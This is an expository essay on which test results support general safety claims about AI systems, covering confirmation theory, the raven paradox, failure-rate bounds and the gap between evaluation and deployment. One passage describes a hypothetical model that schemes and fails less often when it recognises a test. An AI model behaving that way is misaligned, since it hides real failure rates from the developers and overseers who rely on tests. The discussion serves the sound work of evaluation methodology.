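# Which test results support a general safety claim about an AI system, and how dependence between tests weakens that support

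## General safety claims and what it means to support them

A *general safety claim* is a statement about all uses of an AI system, or about its rate of failure over all those uses. For example, a company might say that its model does not help people make weapons, or that it does so extremely rarely. Companies that build AI systems base such claims on tests they run before release, but the claims also cover cases that nobody tested.

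Suppose that a developer puts 520 requests for dangerous help to a language model, and the model refuses all 520. What may the developer now say about the model? (The figure is a realistic one. AdvBench, among the most widely cited public collections of harmful requests, has 520 of them, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses it to work out what a spotless result is worth.)

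The developer knows only that one model, in one configuration, refused those particular requests, and many general statements fit that record equally well. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, traces this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits both the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", Goodman's word for things that are green if first examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Likewise, the 520 refusals fit both "the model refuses dangerous requests" and "the model refuses dangerous requests worded like the ones in this collection". Only the first statement covers requests worded differently, so more requests from the same collection may never distinguish the two. Reynolds therefore treats support as belonging to a stated inference from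 particular results to particular unseen cases, not to a benchmark as such, so the developer has to begin by saying exactly what the claim is.

### Never, rarely and cannot

"The model never helps with such requests" is a universal claim. A single case where the model helps refutes it, but no number of refusals proves it, because the model might still help with a request that nobody has tried.

"The model helps with fewer than one in 100 such requests" is a claim about a rate, so a single failure doesn't refute it. At a rate of exactly 1 percent, 520 requests would produce about five failures on average, so two or three would be consistent with the claim, while thirty would be strong evidence against it. No count strictly contradicts a rate, but a high enough count makes the claimed rate too implausible to defend. Where to draw the line between two and thirty is a choice, and the developer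 should make it before the test. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed and so far unvalidated framework for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, requires a tolerable rate to be fixed in advance. If a test is too small to show that the true rate is below the tolerable one, Srivastava calls the claim "unresolved" rather than safe. The gap between "never" and "rarely" also grows with use, since a model that fails once in 10,000 requests will fail about 100 times in a million.

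"Nothing anyone tries will get this help out of the model" is a claim about capability. It covers every method as well as every request, including rewordings, long conversations, added tools and further training. One success by any method refutes it, but a failed attempt may only mean that the tester chose a poor method. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from an earlier generation of models. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (flaws that let data spill into neighbouring memory). Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and a procedure, and it exploited 71 percent with one attempt and 100 percent with several. Taking 5 percent as the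 model's limit would therefore have underestimated it by a factor of twenty.

A tester who cannot make a model do something has to assume a good deal to conclude that the model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list the main assumptions in *Declare and Justify*: that the testers have thought of every route to harm, that any system able to do the real dangerous task could also do the simpler task that stands in for it, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They think a developer might be able to defend these assumptions when the concern is human misuse, partly because testers can have more access to the model than attackers do. They see no way at present to defend them when the concern is a system acting on its own.

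A "cannot" claim implies the matching "never" claim, which implies that the rate is below one in 100 or any other threshold above zero. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, a model may know how to help make a nerve agent and still refuse every such request over years of use.

Published claims seldom fit these forms exactly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose. Its list of claim types includes claims that a system is acceptably safe without qualification, that it is at least as safe as its predecessor, that it is safe within stated limits (such as text-only input from authorised employees), and that it lacks some ability or form of access. Most of these take one of the three forms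 above once someone supplies the numbers. A comparison with a predecessor compares two rates, for example, and stated limits narrow the set of uses. But the numbers are often missing, and the review found that comparative claims frequently rest on a baseline without a threshold. Claims about access are a partial exception. If a developer says that a system cannot reach the internet because it has no connection, inspecting the network is better evidence than any number of prompts.

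### What counts as one trial

A *trial* is whatever a test counts as one unit. A *failure* is a trial in which the system does what the claim rules out, and every other trial is a *pass*. A test has a *clean result* if every trial is a pass. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a trial drawn by a stated method is a failure.

All of these quantities depend on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. Someone has to decide what counts as help, and a judge who flags borderline answers will find more failures in the same transcripts than a lenient one. Kaur also names the attack method, the threat model (which harm, and by whom) and the sampling method. Changing any of these can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

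The same data can also give different failure rates, depending on whether testers count responses or prompts. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Testers therefore often sample several responses to each prompt. Five responses to each of 520 prompts make 2,600 responses. If exactly one is harmful, the failure rate is 1 in 2,600 by response and 1 in 520 by prompt, counting a prompt as failed if any of its responses is harmful.

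Kaur finds this ambiguity in Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that four of the 328 prompts held back for testing, about 1.2 percent, produced a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, but if one was enough to flag a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 of them, or 0.24 to 1.2 percent of all responses. Kaur holds that a claim about deployment needs the rate by response, since responses are what users receive. That seems right for ordinary users, but the rate by prompt is closer to the danger from a person who wants the dangerous answer and can ask again.

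For agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, a trial has to be a larger unit, the run. Each step depends on the steps before it, so a run of 200 steps is not 200 trials. Red-teaming, in which a person attacks a model to find its faults, raises the same problem. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes and adapts each to the last reply has carried out one trial. Kaur regards counting the probes separately as the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the statistics in their own favour. Where in the run the tester looks for failure also matters, because, as Srivastava points out, an agent can deliver a correct final answer after overstepping its authority on the way.

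In the running example a trial is one prompt with one response, and the result is clean: 520 trials, no failures.

### Confirmation and the odds

Philosophers of science have used "confirm" in two senses, both weaker than the everyday sense of settling something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) distinguishes the view that evidence confirms a hypothesis if it leaves the hypothesis probable from the view that it does so if it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. A positive test for a very rare disease makes the disease more probable but can still leave it improbable. The second sense is the useful one for test results, which *confirm* a claim if they raise its probability at all.

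Under this definition, a result can confirm a claim only if the opposite result would have counted against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the rule with a forensic psychiatrist who treats a child's report of abuse as a sign of the father's guilt, but would have treated the child's silence the same way. Developers can make a milder version of this mistake. If they would have dismissed a harmful answer because the prompt was unrealistic, they cannot count a refusal of that prompt as support.

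How far a result raises the probability depends on what the claim is up against. Take one specific *rival hypothesis*, such as a failure rate of 10 percent. The odds of the claim are its probability divided by the probability of the rival, and Bayes' rule gives the new odds from the old:

P(claim | result) / P(rival | result) = [P(claim) / P(rival)] × [P(result | claim) / P(result | rival)]

The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the rival is true. Above 1 it supports the claim, below 1 it supports the rival, and at 1 the result is worthless for choosing between them. (Kaur puts the riskier hypothesis on top, so in that paper figures below 1 favour safety.)

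Suppose the claim is that the model never complies with such requests, and the rival hypothesis is that it complies with 10 percent of them. A refusal has probability 1 under the claim and 0.9 under the rival, so one refusal has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.9 = 1.11. Ten independent refusals have a ratio of (1/0.9)¹⁰ = 2.87. Someone who began with even odds should now give the claim a probability of about 74 percent, and someone who began at 10 percent should now give it about 24 percent. The refusals support the claim for both people, but the second still has good reason to think it false. If the rival rate were 0.1 percent, one refusal would barely support the claim, because its likelihood ratio would be only 1.001.

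A failure changes the odds far more than a pass does. If the claim is that the system never fails, a single failure reduces the odds of the claim to zero. A failure also counts heavily against a claim about a failure rate. If the claimed rate is 1 percent and the rival rate is 10 percent, one failure multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.01/0.10, or one tenth, whereas one pass multiplies them by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. It takes 25 passes to outweigh one failure.

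Kaur derives the required ratio from the starting odds and from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad and the odds start even, the developer needs a ratio of 100. It takes 44 independent refusals to reach that ratio against the rival hypothesis that the model fails to refuse 10 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic explains why refusals are weak evidence for a "cannot" claim. The rival hypothesis is that the model has the ability but does not show it under the method used. If such a model would refuse every plainly worded request, a string of refusals is equally probable under both hypotheses, and the ratio stays at 1 whether there are 520 requests or five million. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on what a model can do. This is correct if "establish"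 means prove, but probably too strong if it means support. If a method would succeed nine times in ten against a model that has the ability, one unsuccessful attempt has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 in favor of the "cannot" claim. The disagreement is over whether anyone can know that success rate, since Barnett and Thiergart see no principled way to tell how much of a model's ability the testers have drawn out.

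Multiplying the ratios, as in the step from 1.11 to 2.87, is valid only for independent trials. Trials are *independent* if, once the failure rate is fixed, knowing some outcomes doesn't help predict the others. They are *identically distributed* if the tester draws each of them in the same way from the same pool, so that every trial has the same chance of failing. Drawing a ball from an urn, putting it back and shaking the urn before the next draw satisfies both conditions. The definition of independence fixes the failure rate because, to somebody who does not know the rate, early refusals are a reason to expect more refusals, and without that nobody could learn anything from a test. Independence excludes any further link between particular trials. If the developer sends one prompt ten times to a model whose settings make it repeat itself exactly, the last nine refusals add no evidence and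 the ratio remains 1.11. Prompts written from a common template usually fall somewhere between that case and ten independent draws.

### From the test to use

Even a large likelihood ratio is directly about only the failure rate inside the test. Applying it to the model's behaviour in use requires enough trials, trials that represent use, and behaviour that stays the same outside the test. Kaur gives much the same three requirements, but the last is broader and requires that passing reflect a lasting property of the model, not merely that it has learned to pass.

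The number of trials is the easiest to check. If a system has no failures in 520 independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.57 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

Whether the trials represent real use depends on two distributions. The *test distribution* is how often each kind of case occurs in the test, and the *deployment distribution* is how often it occurs in use. Suppose a model fails only on requests in one language, the test contains almost none of these, and most of the model's users write in that language. A test of nearly any size will find no failures, even though the failure rate in use can be close to 100 percent. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the two distributions, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures in use. Kaur also compared the wording of AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On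 a scale of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and under 0.06 with the real queries. This difference is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because the queries came from ordinary use and people who write harmful test prompts by hand are trying to imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show how well they succeed.

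The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the real world. One reason it gives is that no set of tests can anticipate every way of failing. A different gap opens when a model responds to the test situation itself. Even a test that matched deployment exactly in topics and wording would then mislead if something else in the set-up marked it as a test. In a hypothetical case from *The Evaluation Differential*, by Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), a model schemes (pursues hidden aims by deception) in 5 percent of test trials, and the developer claims a rate below 10 percent in use. If being in a test lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25 percent and the claim is false, although the test appeared to support it. The test would still establish that the model can scheme, since a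 failure in a test is a real failure, but the low rate does not carry over to use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score cannot reveal this difference, however many runs it includes, unless someone measures the model's behaviour separately in test-like and use-like settings.

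## Which passes count as support

Most of what a model does in ordinary use is a pass, meaning that it doesn't count against the safety claim. Suppose the claim is that the model refuses every request for dangerous help. The model may answer thousands of questions about recipes and spreadsheets in a day, and each answer is a pass because it gives no dangerous help. Two principles of confirmation, each hard to reject, imply that every one of these answers supports the claim, though few people would say so. Philosophers have argued about how to respond to this since the 1940s, and their debate helps testers separate passes that test a safety claim from passes that don't.

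### The raven paradox

*Nicod's condition* is the principle that instances of a generalisation confirm it, so a black raven confirms "all ravens are black". The *equivalence condition* is the principle that whatever confirms a statement also confirms any logically equivalent statement, since the two make the same claim.

Fitelson and Hawthorne's *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens* describes what Carl Hempel derived from these two principles. "All ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", because each rules out only ravens that are not black. A white shoe is a non-black non-raven, so by Nicod's condition it confirms the second statement. By the equivalence condition it also confirms the first, so a person could gather evidence about the colour of ravens by examining shoes.

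The same derivation applies to requests and refusals. If a model either refuses or answers every request, "the model refuses every dangerous request" is equivalent to "every request that the model answers is harmless". An answered request for a cake recipe is an instance of the second statement, so it also confirms the first. A developer could apparently build a safety case entirely from answers to harmless requests.

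Hempel and Nelson Goodman both accepted Hempel's conclusion. W. V. Quine instead restricted Nicod's condition to natural kinds, which are classes whose members really resemble one another. Ravens form such a class and non-ravens don't, so on this view a white shoe confirms nothing about either. The restriction has some appeal for safety tests because "harmless requests", like "non-ravens", seems to be defined only by what it excludes. But Rinard points out in *A New Bayesian Solution to the Paradox of the Ravens* that the restriction rules out too much, because "all ravens are non-white" seems to draw support from its instances although "non-white" is no more natural than "non-black". The restriction also allows some cases it should exclude. Fitelson and Hawthorne report a result by Patrick Maher that an instance can fail to confirm a generalisation even when both of its terms pick out natural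 kinds.

### What the tester knows before looking

Hempel thought that people resist his conclusion because they confuse it with a different one. Suppose someone picks an object knowing nothing about it, and learns that it is white and not a raven. The object could have been a white raven, which would have refuted the claim that all ravens are black. Now suppose the person already knows that the object is a shoe before looking at its colour. No colour would count against the claim, so looking does not test it.

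Fitelson and Hawthorne show that Hempel's own theory of confirmation does not allow this distinction, because it implies that evidence which confirms a hypothesis by itself still confirms it whatever else one knows. Bayesian theory does allow it, because it always measures confirmation relative to background knowledge. In the first case, it compares the probability of the claim given "white and not a raven" with its probability given no evidence. In the second, it compares the probability given "white and not a raven" with the probability given "not a raven", which the person already knew.

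Finding that a model answered a harmless request can support the claim that it never helps with dangerous requests, but only if the tester didn't already know the request was harmless. Suppose a developer draws a request from the log of those the model answered, and then has somebody check whether it was dangerous. This tests the claim, because a dangerous request would show it to be false. If the developer instead picks a request for a cake recipe and watches the model answer it, the answer tests nothing, because no response to that request would count as dangerous help.

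To compare how strongly each kind of pass supports the safety claim, suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous and the model answers all the harmless ones. The rival hypothesis is that it also answers 10 percent of the dangerous ones.

| What the tester knows first | What the tester then finds | Likelihood ratio | Passes needed to equal one targeted refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is dangerous | The model refused it | 1.11 | 1 |
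| The model answered the request | The request was harmless | 1.00001 | about 10,500 |
| Nothing: a random draw from all traffic | It was not a dangerous request that got an answer | 1.00001 | about 10,500 |
| The request is harmless | The model answered it | 1 | no number is enough |

The figure of 10,500 arises because a random draw is unlikely to expose the fault. Under the rival hypothesis, a draw is a failure only if the request is dangerous (1 in 10,000) and the model answers it (1 in 10), so 1 draw in 100,000 is a failure. A pass therefore has probability 0.99999 under the rival hypothesis and 1 under the claim, so its likelihood ratio is 1/0.99999. Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm of 1/0.9, the ratio for a pass on a dangerous request, is about 10,500 times the logarithm of 1/0.99999. A tester who draws at random must try about 10,000 requests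 to find one that could have refuted the claim.

Random draws are still useful because they include dangerous requests as real users word them, whereas a developer who writes the requests has to guess the wording. An auditor can also narrow the search with a keyword filter. If 1 in 100 of the filtered requests is dangerous, then under the same rival hypothesis about 1 in 1,000 of the answers to them is a failure, and roughly 100 audited answers provide about as much support as one targeted refusal.

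A developer might announce that its model has refused 50,000 dangerous requests this year. Searching those refusals cannot turn up a counterexample, because a counterexample is a dangerous request that the model answered. Several philosophers, including Hempel, have concluded that such a search can give no support. Rinard disagrees, arguing that if all ravens are black, there are probably somewhat more black ravens than one would otherwise have thought, so finding a raven among the black things is slightly more probable if the claim is true. The reasoning is correct, but applied to refusals, it makes the evidence depend on a good independent estimate of how many dangerous requests users sent. If the developer doesn't know whether users sent 50,000 or 55,000, the 50,000 refusals are as consistent with a perfect record as with a failure rate of about 9 percent.

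### Harmless answers in bulk

The last row of the table gives no weight to answers to harmless requests, though most Bayesian writers have given evidence of this kind a little weight. On the standard Bayesian account, a white shoe confirms that all ravens are black, but so weakly that people mistakenly think it gives no support.

Applied to requests, that account needs three assumptions. The first is that answered requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, and the second is that dangerous requests are equally common whether or not the claim is true. Both are plausible. The third, that *answered* requests are also equally common whether or not the claim is true, has odd results. If the claim is false, the model answers some dangerous requests, so to answer no more requests overall it must answer slightly fewer harmless ones. Each harmless answer then very slightly supports the claim, with a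 likelihood ratio of about 1.00001. The same reasoning leads to the absurd conclusion that the claim becomes less probable each time the model refuses a cake recipe.

Fitelson and Hawthorne avoid the third assumption by proving less. They ask only how much more a black raven supports the claim than a white shoe does, and leave open whether the shoe supports it at all. Let p be the probability that a raven is black if the claim is false. Let r be the number of times more probable it is, if the claim is true, that a random object is non-black than that it is a raven, and let q be the same number if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio of a black raven, divided by that of a non-black non-raven, is then

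[q − (1 − p)] / (p × r)

When q and r are both large and nearly equal, this is about 1/p. In the example, p is 0.9 and q and r are both close to 10,000, so a refused dangerous request has a likelihood ratio about 1.11 times that of an answered harmless one. This advantage is small for one request, but over 100 requests of each kind it compounds to a factor of about 37,600.

Karmon (2026) objects in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?* (*Philosophy of Science*) that comparing one raven with one shoe misses the difficulty. People see far more white shoes, green apples and brown tables than ravens, and many negligible amounts of support can add up to a large one. Karmon adds them up under the standard assumptions. Let x be the number of black ravens one expects for each non-black raven if the claim is false. Measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, a black raven gives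 support of log(1 + 1/x), and all the non-black non-ravens one expects to see per black raven together give about 1/(1 + x). With a rival failure rate of 10 percent, x is 9. The refusal then contributes 0.105, and the 9,999 harmless answers that come with it together contribute nearly as much, 0.100.

Karmon illustrates the problem with a grandmother who never saw a raven, but who lived more than twice as long as her grandchild and saw more than twice as many other things. On the standard account, she could have better evidence about the colour of ravens than a grandchild who has seen plenty of them. The problem is worse for a language model because it handles so much traffic. A million answers to requests for cake recipes would multiply the odds of the safety claim by about 22,000, even if the model had never received a dangerous request. For all the non-ravens together to contribute less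 than 1 percent as much as the ravens, one would have to be practically certain in advance that if not all ravens are black, none are. Karmon finds that Bayesian accounts with other assumptions also need implausible starting probabilities if each non-raven is to give some support while all of them together give only a negligible amount. Karmon concludes that a white shoe must give no support at all, and that statistics alone can't explain why.

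Rinard had already reached the first half of that conclusion by dropping the third assumption. People estimate the number of black things by adding up black ravens, black chairs and so on, so their estimate depends on what they believe about the colour of ravens. Nobody estimates the number of ravens by adding up black ravens, white ravens and so on. Learning that all ravens are black should therefore raise one's estimate of the number of black things but leave one's estimates of the number of ravens and of white shoes unchanged. On these assumptions, seeing a white shoe neither supports nor undermines the claim that all ravens are black. Karmon replies that this result depends on a view about which kinds are natural, not on anything particularly Bayesian.

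Karmon seems right about that, but the point is only a small problem for safety testing. A general solution has to cover every pair of properties, whereas a developer needs a reason that holds for one system. Developers often have such a reason. For example, how a model responds to requests for cake recipes has no evident connection with how it responds to requests for nerve agents. Where there is a connection, the developer should take it into account. If a model that readily answers harmless questions about poisons is also more likely to answer dangerous ones, its harmless answers are weak evidence against the claim.

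Unlike the million cake recipes, a million random draws from traffic do test the claim, because about 100 of them will be dangerous requests. If the model refused all 100, those refusals multiply the odds by about 37,600, while the other 999,900 draws leave the odds unchanged.

### A positive instance that counts against the claim

Even a refused dangerous request can be bad news. The statistician I. J. Good showed this in 1967 with an example that Fitelson and Hawthorne call a knock-down counterexample to the unrestricted form of Nicod's condition. Suppose we know that the world is in one of two states:

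- There are 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other colour, and 1 million other birds.
- There are 1,000 black ravens, 1 white raven, and 1 million other birds.

Suppose a bird picked at random is a black raven. The probability of this is 100/1,000,100, or about 1 in 10,000, in the first state and 1,000/1,001,001, or about 1 in 1,000, in the second. The black raven is an instance of "all ravens are black", yet picking one is about ten times as probable if that statement is false. Someone who began with even odds should now give the statement a probability of about 9 percent.

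The birds have a plausible counterpart in the traffic of an AI system. Suppose that either the model refuses every dangerous request and most attackers have given up, or one attempt in about a thousand succeeds, word has got round, and ten times as many people are trying. A developer who samples the traffic and comes across a refused attempt has found a positive instance of the safety claim. It is also a sign that attackers are active, which on these assumptions is a sign that the model is not safe. (Correlation between trials can make a pass lower confidence too, by a different route.)

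The result depends on how the instance was found. If the developer had written the dangerous request and sent it to the model, the number of attackers would not matter. The refusal would have probability 1 in the first state and 1,000/1,001 in the second, so it would support the claim slightly. A test report therefore has to state how the testers obtained their cases as well as how many the model passed.

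Background knowledge can even make a white bird that isn't a raven better evidence for "all ravens are black" than another black raven. In an example of Rinard's, we already know that all ravens in the temperate zones are black, and the only open question is whether some white birds in the Arctic are ravens or crows. Another black raven from the temperate zones then adds no support, but finding that one of the white birds is a crow does. Developers can easily be in the same position. Suppose a developer is already sure that its model refuses every plainly dangerous request, but the model has also answered 50 questions about growing bacteria, and nobody has decided whether those answers were dangerous help. Another thousand refusals of plainly dangerous requests would not help decide this, so the developer needs a biologist to read the 50 answers.

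### Looking where a counterexample might be caused

So far, every refused dangerous request has counted equally, provided the tester chose it in the same way. *Resolving the Raven Paradox* objects that no competent researcher weighs evidence this way. Arctic climates have produced white variants of many species, so a researcher checking whether all ravens are black will look for ravens in the Arctic. After many black ravens from Britain, another British one adds hardly any support.

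Random sampling also cannot reach every case that a general claim covers. "All ravens are black" covers ravens that died long ago and ravens not yet hatched, and a claim about all uses of a model covers next year's requests, including attacks that no one has invented yet. To justify treating today's ravens as representative of all ravens, one would have to check that ravens from every relevant environment are black. *Resolving the Raven Paradox* argues that this check is already good evidence for the generalisation, and that random sampling is therefore redundant.

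Its alternative is to list the kinds of case in which something might cause a counterexample, and to examine each kind. A kind qualifies if the researcher has some reason to think that its defining factor, such as an Arctic climate, could produce a counterexample, and is highly confident that no further factor within the kind makes a difference. A modest number of cases is then enough to settle the question for that kind. If no cases exist, the researcher creates some, for example by releasing ravens in the Arctic and observing the colour of later generations. Once the ravens examined in every listed kind have proved to be black, no reason remains to expect an exception, and the best explanation is that something about being a raven causes the colour.

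For a language model, the list might include requests in a language that safety training hardly covered, requests spread over a long conversation, requests in code or cipher, and requests made after a user has trained the model further. If the 520 refused requests in the running example are all short, plainly worded and in English, they may amount to a single kind. Using 20 requests from each of 26 kinds would then have been a better test of a claim about all requests.

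One objection is that nobody can list every kind, just as Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can think of every route to harm. *Resolving the Raven Paradox* accepts that a diligent search may take many scientists decades or longer, but argues that the list can shrink as research goes on. For example, someone trying to show that all sodium salts burn yellow faces an enormous number of compounds and crystal forms. But after several sodium halides (the compounds of sodium with chlorine, fluorine and similar elements) have all burned yellow, a chemist can treat the halides as one kind and move on.

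This answer works for chemistry, where chemists can use a well-tested theory to decide which compounds belong together. Testers of language models have much less theory to go on. If a model refuses in three rare languages, that may be a reason to treat all rare languages as one kind. But the second condition requires high confidence that nothing else within the kind matters, and it is hard to see how testers would get that confidence.

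Even if the list of kinds is complete, confidence about each kind need not give confidence about all of them together, as *Resolving the Raven Paradox* also concedes. Suppose a tester is 95 percent sure that each of 20 kinds is free of failures. If the doubts are independent, the probability that all 20 are free of failures is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. An incomplete list also limits what passes in the listed kinds can show. If the tester thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the model fails in some unlisted kind, and those passes carry no information about that chance, then no number of them can raise the probability of the universal claim above 80 percent.

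Going through a list therefore can't establish "never", as the reply argues. The method is still useful for choosing tests, since testing the hardest cases one can think of is better than running more of the same. It would be more honest for the developer to claim safety for the kinds of cases examined and treat the completeness of the list as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Unlisted kinds also make Goodman's problem important in practice. "The model is safe" and "the model is safe until some untested condition holds" fit the same passes, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same emeralds. The grue hypothesis seems contrived because nothing we know about minerals would make their colour depend on when somebody examined them, but the rival hypothesis about an AI system is often plausible. The untested condition may be a longer conversation, a new tool, or the absence of signs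 by which a model could recognise a test. A developer can separate the two hypotheses only by testing the model under that condition, or by finding grounds other than passes, such as knowledge of how the system works, for thinking that the condition makes no difference.

### Evidence that discriminates

Safety engineers have turned the central idea here into a working rule. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter way of building assurance cases, a broader class of structured arguments that includes safety cases. Under this approach, evidence must both fit a claim and discriminate between the claim and its negation, called the counterclaim.

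Their example concerns a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether each outcome is correct. Suppose engineers validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. The old validation gives no information about how the oracle handles the changed requirements, so the evidence is equally probable whether the oracle is sound or not. Without further information, its weight is zero, although an assessor might well say that the oracle is probably sound given such evidence. The example also applies to the 520 refusals if an automated judge scored them. If the developer checked that judge only on an older model, and the new model gives dangerous help in a style that the old one never used, the judge's good record may have no bearing on the result.

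To measure the weight of evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby turn to *confirmation measures*, formulas for how strongly evidence supports a claim. One, which Good developed out of wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the quantity that Karmon adds up. Another, due to John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, takes the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, subtracts its probability if the counterclaim is true, and divides by the sum of the two:

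[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The measure of support runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for evidence that favors neither hypothesis. One targeted refusal, tested against a rival hypothesis with a 10 percent failure rate, scores 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. A random draw from traffic scores 0.000005, and a cake recipe scores 0. The black raven in Good's example scores −0.82.

However, "not c" is rarely one hypothesis. If the claim is that the model never gives dangerous help, its negation covers every failure rate above zero, and the probability of the evidence given the negation is an average over these rates, weighted by how plausible each one is. If the 520 refusals are treated as independent, the measure is almost exactly 1 against a failure rate of 10 percent, 0.25 against a rate of 0.1 percent, and 0.54 if the two rates are equally plausible. A developer who quotes a single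 figure is therefore assuming how unsafe an unsafe model would be, and ought to state that assumption.

Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities. They think rough judgements such as "low" or "high" bring most of the benefit, because the assessor still has to ask how probable the same evidence would be if the system were unsafe. Asking this counters confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as favouring what one already believes. It quickly shows that the cake recipes don't count as support, and neither do red-team attacks that would have failed against safe and unsafe models alike.

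They make a related demand on the reasoning that links one claim to another. When a developer argues that a whole system is safe because every item on a list, such as a list of hazards, is under control, they require evidence that the list is complete. Without that evidence, the developer must state the gap openly. This won't supply the missing kinds of request, but it stops a developer from moving silently from "safe in the 26 kinds we tried" to "safe".

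*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the framework to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. One claim in that case is that incident monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. This claim faces a *defeater*, a specific reason to doubt that the evidence supports it. The developer may rebut the defeater, reduce its force, or sometimes change the system or the argument until only minor doubt remains. If significant doubt remains, the case fails to establish its main claim. Confirmation measures can help in judging whether the remaining evidence is enough, but the amount needed presumably depends on the use, particularly on how much harm the system could do.

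## A run of passes when trials are independent

Suppose that the 520 refusals in the running example are independent trials, and that every request had the same probability p of getting dangerous help. The model then refuses the first request with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p)², and all the requests in a test of size n with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Nearly everything that a clean result can show follows from this expression. (Correlated prompts make a clean result weaker evidence than the figures here suggest.)

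A model that helps with 1 request in 100 has about a 0.5 percent chance of refusing all 520. But a model that helps with 1 in 1,000 has a 59 percent chance of refusing them all, and one that helps with 1 in 10,000 has a 95 percent chance. The developer can largely rule out the first rate, but has no good reason to rule out the other two.

### The upper bound and the rule of three

Testers usually report a clean result as an upper bound on the failure rate. By convention, they rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520), the 0.57 percent mentioned earlier, or about 1 in 174. For small rates the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the *rule of three*, which Kaur credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.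 It is accurate for 520 trials but slightly too high for very small tests. For ten trials it gives 30 percent, while the exact bound is 26 percent.

The "95 percent" means that testers who always compute the bound this way will set it below the true failure rate in at most 5 percent of their tests. The probability that this particular model fails less often than 1 time in 174 need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on how plausible each failure rate was before testing.

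The more familiar error bar, which comes from the central limit theorem and extends about two standard errors either side of the observed rate, is useless here. When the observed rate is zero, the standard error is also zero, so the error bar has no width and would suggest a true failure rate of exactly zero after five refusals as well as after 520. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such error bars are also usually much too narrow on small, specialised benchmarks, and they recommend other methods that are just as easy to apply.

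A tester can also start from a failure rate and work out how many passes would make it implausible:

| True failure rate | Probability of passing all 520 | Trials that bring the probability of a clean result below 5 percent | Probability of "never fails" after 520 passes, starting from even odds against this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.5 percent | 299 | 99.5 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 59 percent | 2,995 | 63 percent |
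| 0.01 percent | 95 percent | 29,956 | 51 percent |

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower requires ten times as many trials. Of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed, seven have at least 299 items, but the largest has 2,100, so none is big enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

Comparing two models takes more trials than bounding the failure rate of one. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model fails on 0.5 percent of requests when its predecessor failed on 1 percent. Kaur calculates that the developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is about 23 percent.

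### How the rival changes the result

The last column of the table shows how strongly the same 520 refusals support "never fails" against three rival hypotheses. Against a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.95, or 1.05, so someone who began with even odds between the two ends up 51 percent confident that the system never fails.

Now suppose the rival hypothesis is that the model has some failure rate, with every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible. Averaged over all those rates, the probability of n passes in a row is 1/(n + 1), which is 1/521 for 520 passes. The likelihood ratio is therefore 521, and the probability of "never fails" rises from 50 percent to 99.8 percent.

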